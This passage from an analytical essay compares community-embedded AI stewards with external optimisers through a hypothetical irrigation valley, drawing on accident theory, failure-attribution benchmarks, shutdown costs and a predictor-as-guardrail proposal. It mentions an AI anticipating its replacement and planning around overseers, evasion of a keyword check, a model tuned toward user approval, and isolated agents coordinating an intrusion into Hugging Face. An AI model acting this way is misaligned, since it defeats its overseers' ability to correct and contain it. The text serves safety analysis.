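The closest ecological example with a measured result is the automatic gates in Thailand's Lampang province, which shortened the wait for water at the far end of a ditch. But the gates have a fixed target and don't learn from the farmers, so the result is weak evidence about whether a system that keeps adapting to its community would do better. Wait times also don't measure what happened to the river below the last farm.

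EcoCast, a fishing tool in California, comes closer to an embedded design. *A Dynamic Ocean Management Tool to Reduce Bycatch and Support Sustainable Fisheries* (Hazen, Scales et al., 2018) describes how it uses satellite data and past catch records to predict each day where boats are likely to find swordfish and where their nets might trap turtles, sea lions or sharks. Managers can change how much weight the tool gives each species, for example after boats catch too many of one. Closures that moved with the animals could be two to ten times smaller than the existing fixed closure and still protect the endangered species.

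That result comes from applying the model to past conditions. It doesn't measure how many turtles survived once fishing crews used the forecasts, or whether crews took low-risk forecasts as permission to fish harder. EcoCast has a means of correction, which the Thai project largely lacked, but only the Thai project measured an outcome instead of modelling it. A stronger case would have both a means of correction and a measured outcome, along with a record of times when local people overruled the system and turned out to be right.

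### What a matched comparison would take

The experiments on social media feeds compared similar groups of people, but each tested one way of ordering posts against another on the same platform. Every version operated within the same company and social world, so the results bear on how to design a feed, and only indirectly on whether embedding is safer than external optimisation.

A matched comparison can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI tested the April 2025 model on a small share of its users before release, which was a sound way to isolate the effect of the update. The trial gave a misleading result because it measured what users liked.

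A water authority responsible for twelve valleys could produce better evidence by randomly assigning six of them an AI steward that answers to farmers and a council, and the other six a yield optimiser with a legal cap on withdrawals, both built on the same model. Independent gauges would record the flow at each valley's mouth and in neighbouring valleys, in case the harm moved there. The trial would have to run through at least one drought, and measurement would have to continue after the authority switched the systems off, since the X experiment found that an algorithm's influence can persist after it is switched off. Twelve valleys would still be too few to detect rare disasters.

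Even that trial would test only systems of today's ability. GPT-4o did nothing to stop OpenAI from replacing it, but we cannot learn from it how a system would behave if it foresaw its replacement and could act on that. Meta may be the best available stand-in for such a system, since it is a capable party that could study its overseers and plan around them. It obeyed in Taiwan, where disobedience would have cost more than the whole market was worth. In Japan, where the check was a keyword search, it learned the keywords. But a company is made of people who can resign, leak documents or go to prison. The investigation of Meta relied on documents that Reuters had obtained, and an AI steward might leave no such records.

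## Whether failures are harder to locate and contain

If an AI steward harmed a valley, people there would have to notice the harm, find its cause, and stop it without doing further damage. A design can make one of these tasks easier and another harder, so it helps to compare embedded and separate systems on each task.

### A crash that took minutes to stop and years to explain

The Flash Crash began at 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, when US share prices started to fall steeply. The Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 998.5 points, or about 9%, most of it within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. Traders noticed the crash immediately. At 2:45, before anyone knew what had gone wrong, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the main share-index future for five seconds, and the future's price began to recover.

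Finding the cause took much longer. In September 2010, two US regulators traced the fall to a mutual fund company's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The futures exchange's operator disputed that the program was to blame. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but researchers still disagree about how much his orders mattered.

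Nobody had built these trading programs to be part of a community. The selling program was close to an external optimiser, because it had a fixed target and treated trading volume as independent of its own actions, even though its sales helped to raise that volume. The effects of separately built systems can therefore still interact.

### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents after the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains that the theory is based on two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or immediately understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part quickly affects many others. Perrow argued that systems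 with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. He thought people shouldn't build such a system if those accidents could be catastrophic.

An embedded steward has a good deal of interactive complexity, because each feedback channel gives farmers, sensors or the council another way to affect it. How tightly it is coupled depends on the design. If a complaint opens a gate within a minute, a mistaken complaint can flood a field before anyone checks it. If complaints affect only the next morning's schedule, and a reservoir holds three days' water, people have time to correct a mistake. But the feedback claim relies on quick correction, and a slower channel delays water to a dry field.

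Some researchers replied to Perrow that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, yet have few accidents. Dulac and colleagues answer that these systems are safe because they are loosely coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it does harm. Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds complexity. Designers can also remove hazards, simplify a system or loosen its links.

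### Accidents in which every part works

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), the engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. She starts from constraints that a system must never violate, such as a minimum flow at the valley's mouth. Controllers, which may be people or software, enforce these constraints. Each controller acts on a model of the system's current state and updates that model from feedback. If the model is wrong, the controller can cause an accident even though every part works as designed.

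Suppose the council replaces its telephone line for complaints with a long online form. Complaints fall by half. The steward treats the drop as evidence that farmers are satisfied and sends more water to the upper farms, while the council sees the same figures and cuts its inspections. By August, farms at the end of the canal have no water. The form, the steward and the council have all worked as intended, so an investigator looking for a broken part won't find one.

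Leveson distinguishes three levels of cause. Here, the event is the loss of water, and the condition that led directly to it is the steward's misreading of the complaints. The systemic cause is that nobody checked how the new form would affect safety. Fixing systemic causes prevents the widest range of accidents, because the same weakness can lead to many events. Leveson also observes that accidents usually follow a change, and proposes monitoring the assumptions that a design's safety depends on. The council had assumed that farmers report dry fields, and could have tested that assumption by visiting a few farms each month.

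Leveson's model doesn't automatically favour the simpler system. A yield optimiser that receives only harvest figures has fewer controllers that can be wrong, but it has no safety constraint covering the river and no feedback that would reveal a violation. The embedded steward can have both the constraint and the feedback, but it also has more places where a wrong model of the valley can persist, especially if the council learns about the valley mainly from the steward.

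### Noticing the harm

A conventional program often stops with an error message when something goes wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) warns that an agent built on a language model can fail silently instead, and that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

Advocates of embedding can reply that a community has many observers. Suppose each of 40 farmers has a 5% chance per day of noticing and reporting a fault. If they notice faults independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it that day is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. But if they all rely on the steward's dashboard, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the chance could be little better than 5%. Farmers also can't report harm they don't recognise.

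A separate system can have the same observers. The water office could give farmers a telephone number for reporting dry fields and keep the yield optimiser's objective fixed. The advantage in noticing harm therefore comes mostly from informed people who can reach someone with authority. An embedded design is more likely to include such people, but their reports don't have to be used to train the system.

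### Searching for the cause

Delay makes a cause harder to find. Suppose damage appears 30 days after the change that caused it. If one component changes every day, investigators have 30 candidate changes. If ten components change every day, they have 300. Changes to two different components may also have interacted to cause the damage. Ten components form 45 pairs, and each pair has 30 × 30 combinations of changes, which gives 40,500 possible combinations.

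If investigators can rerun the month, they don't have to check every change. They can undo the later half of the changes, see whether the damage still occurs, and keep halving the remaining candidates. Finding the change responsible takes at most five reruns with 30 candidates and nine with 300. But if two changes caused the damage together, this search finds the later one and can miss the earlier one. Investigators also can't rerun a real valley, only the software in a simulation, so the answer depends on how well the simulation predicts what farmers would have done.

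If a yield optimiser never changed, people investigating a new failure could rule out a recent change to the AI, but not to the sensors, the crops or the farmers' habits. However, operators rarely leave AI software unchanged for years, so a fair comparison would give both systems the same updates. The embedded steward's failures would then be harder to trace because of what it learns locally and because people and rules keep changing it. Saving a copy of the steward and its inputs every day would make them easier to trace.

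Failures in teams of AI agents can be hard to locate even when investigators have a complete log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 such teams in a data set called Who&When. For each failure, they looked for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the failures, and were unsure about 15–30% of their initial labels. Automated methods identified the responsible agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the exact step in at most 14.2%, and some did worse than guessing.

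Scores have risen a great deal since then but are still low for long logs. The table gives the highest scores from three 2026 sources: Luo, Ling and Fang's *CoLFA*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues' *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, and *LongRCA Bench*, which introduced a set of 1,140 long failures.

| Set of failures | Average length | Right agent | Exact step | Source of the step score |
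| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 9 steps | 71% | 55% | Luo and colleagues |
| Who&When, hand-built team | 52 steps | 82% | 39% | Zheng and colleagues |
| LongRCA | 156 steps | 54% | 24% | *LongRCA Bench* |

A random guess would find the right step in a 156-step log less than 1% of the time, so 24% is useful, but it still misses the right step in about three of every four failures. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Luo and colleagues showed the models the correct answer to each Who&When task but not to the LongRCA tasks, and the 39% appears to come from only 28 logs. A council investigating a ruined season would rarely have a correct answer to work from. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) didn't use one in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Using the much older GPT-4o, they reconstructed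 how errors passed from agent to agent and found the exact step in 50% of the shorter logs and 33% of the longer ones.

Failures with a single planted cause are much easier to trace than other failures. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a collection of 12,326 failures that researchers produced by injecting errors into agents' runs. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, found the decisive step in 91% of the failures they tested from that collection, compared with 45% and 33% on the two parts of Who&When. They had trained their method on other failures from the same collection, which explains some of the difference. But GPT-5.6 Luna, which they simply asked to check each step in turn, showed a similar gap, with 64% on the planted errors and 32% and 19% on Who&When. A water office that tested its investigators with planted faults would therefore probably overestimate how well they could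 explain real ones.

There may sometimes be no single right answer about which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently marked the steps that caused each of 289 failures, and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might blame an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another might consider that a reasonable way to start. The paper concludes that models' low scores partly reflect benchmarks that accept only one answer. That explanation makes the models look better, but it doesn't help a council that needs to know what to repair. The paper suggests starting with the steps that every expert marked.

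Reruns can settle some of these disputes. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, recommends replaying a failed case while changing only the model, its instructions or its tools. If no single change explains the failure, the case keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". This prevents developers from retraining a model to work around a broken tool. Repeated searching also helps. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), which used 50 failures with very large logs, it raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score from 0.47 to 0.61. F1 combines the share of reported causes that are correct with the share of real causes that the search finds.

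None of these studies compares an embedded system with a separate one, and most of their agents did office-style tasks such as finding information on the web. The results support the objection only indirectly, by showing that long histories and many contributors make the causes of failures hard to find. An embedded steward would usually have both, but so would a large external optimiser made up of many agents. In either system, responsibility could be so diffuse that nobody looks for the cause.

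### The cost of switching off

While the search goes on, the council has to decide whether to leave the steward running. Switching it off is worthwhile if the expected loss from leaving it on is greater than the cost of a shutdown. Suppose a faulty steward would cause $10 million in losses if left running, and a shutdown would prevent all of them. If trained crews can take over the gates for $100,000, the council should switch the steward off once the probability that it is at fault exceeds 1%. If the crews have gone and a shutdown would cost $4 million in lost crops, that probability has to exceed 40%. The council then needs far stronger evidence, which may take months to gather.

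Organisations often keep a system running despite known problems when stopping it is expensive. Dulac and colleagues report that the Space Shuttle had more than 4,000 components in its most critical categories, and that NASA had issued over 3,000 waivers allowing it to fly with unresolved problems in those components. They add that most high-risk systems would have to shut down if people had to resolve every uncertainty before using them.

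This difficulty depends on how much the valley needs the system, so it can be just as great for an external optimiser that has run the canal for ten years. Embedding may add to it if the steward has learned which farmers exaggerate and which pumps stick in cold weather, because its replacement has to learn all this again. Written records that people can use would reduce the relearning. The automatic gates in Thailand's Lampang province are easier to replace, because the rest can keep working if one fails.

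Tang and Green's kami would have planned end dates, but these limit the disruption of switching off the steward only if the valley actually manages without it. If the council extends the licence every six weeks, nobody finds out whether the crews can still run the gates. Running the gates by hand for a few days each season would test this, whichever system the valley uses.

### Boundaries and backups

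Local scope limits the damage when one steward fails, but not when many valleys install the same faulty update at once. Staggering the updates would give people a chance to notice a fault in the first few valleys before the rest install the update.

Modular boundaries can help with tracing as well as containment. Suppose the steward has separate modules for forecasting demand and setting gates, and only a daily figure for each farm passes between them. If the figures were right on the day the damage began, investigators can concentrate on the gate-setting module. In the earlier example, identifying the faulty component would reduce the 300 candidate changes to 30. However, the boundary has to hold in practice. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation from one another coordinated an intrusion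 into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Redundancy is less reliable than it looks. If two independent controllers each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If they run on the same model and tend to fail under the same conditions, such as a drought, the chance is close to 1%. A safeguard can also cause an accident. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Safeguards can also decay. Leveson notes that the chemical plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak killed thousands in 1984, had many layers of protection, but flawed design, poor maintenance and pressure to save money had undermined them.

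Hand-operated gates are a better backup than a second copy of the steward because they fail for different reasons. Some protections also work when nobody has diagnosed the failure. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. Similarly, a fixed barrier in the valley could preserve the river's minimum flow however the steward sets the gates. It would protect the town downstream from failures caused by a faulty forecast, a captured feedback channel or something nobody ever identifies. The barrier would also protect the town if a yield optimiser controlled the gates. A yield optimiser with such a barrier, independent gauges and a telephone line for complaints would be a much stronger alternative to the embedded steward.

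### A predictor that does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding agents where possible. Its alternative, the Scientist AI, would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research or as a guardrail on an agent. For example, before the valley's allocator opened a gate, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit people had set.

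The Scientist AI would address feedback capture by training towards a fixed objective that doesn't depend on what happens after it gives an answer, so training wouldn't reward it for making farmers easier to please. Bengio and colleagues also expect it to become safer with more computing power, which should bring it closer to the single best solution to its training problem. They present this as a research plan and argue for it without equations. The main uncertainty is whether a very capable predictor would stay free of goals, and they suggest several ways to stop goals from emerging.

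A prediction can still affect what happens. If the system forecasts a water shortage, farmers may fill their tanks early and cause one. To prevent the predictor from steering events, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. That would make its answers safer but sometimes less accurate. In the notation of Trivedi and colleagues, it would predict under P, while P_π describes the world of the farmers who hear the forecast. A second copy of the predictor could check whether publishing a forecast would cause harm and withhold it if so.

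The guardrail also has to limit the combined risk of actions. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of serious harm per plan, and the allocator submits 100 plans a week, each with an independent risk of 0.5%. Every plan passes, but the chance of at least one serious harm that week is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. A limit on the week's total risk would catch this if the predictor had enough information about the valley to estimate how the plans combined. The predictor would need some of the same local information as the steward, including reports from farmers, but not the farmers' approval.

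Switching off a predictor used as a guardrail would not in itself stop the water, since the predictor doesn't run the canal. But if the allocator can't act until the predictor has cleared the action, the valley depends on the predictor too, and the council needs a safe setting for the gates when the predictor is unavailable.
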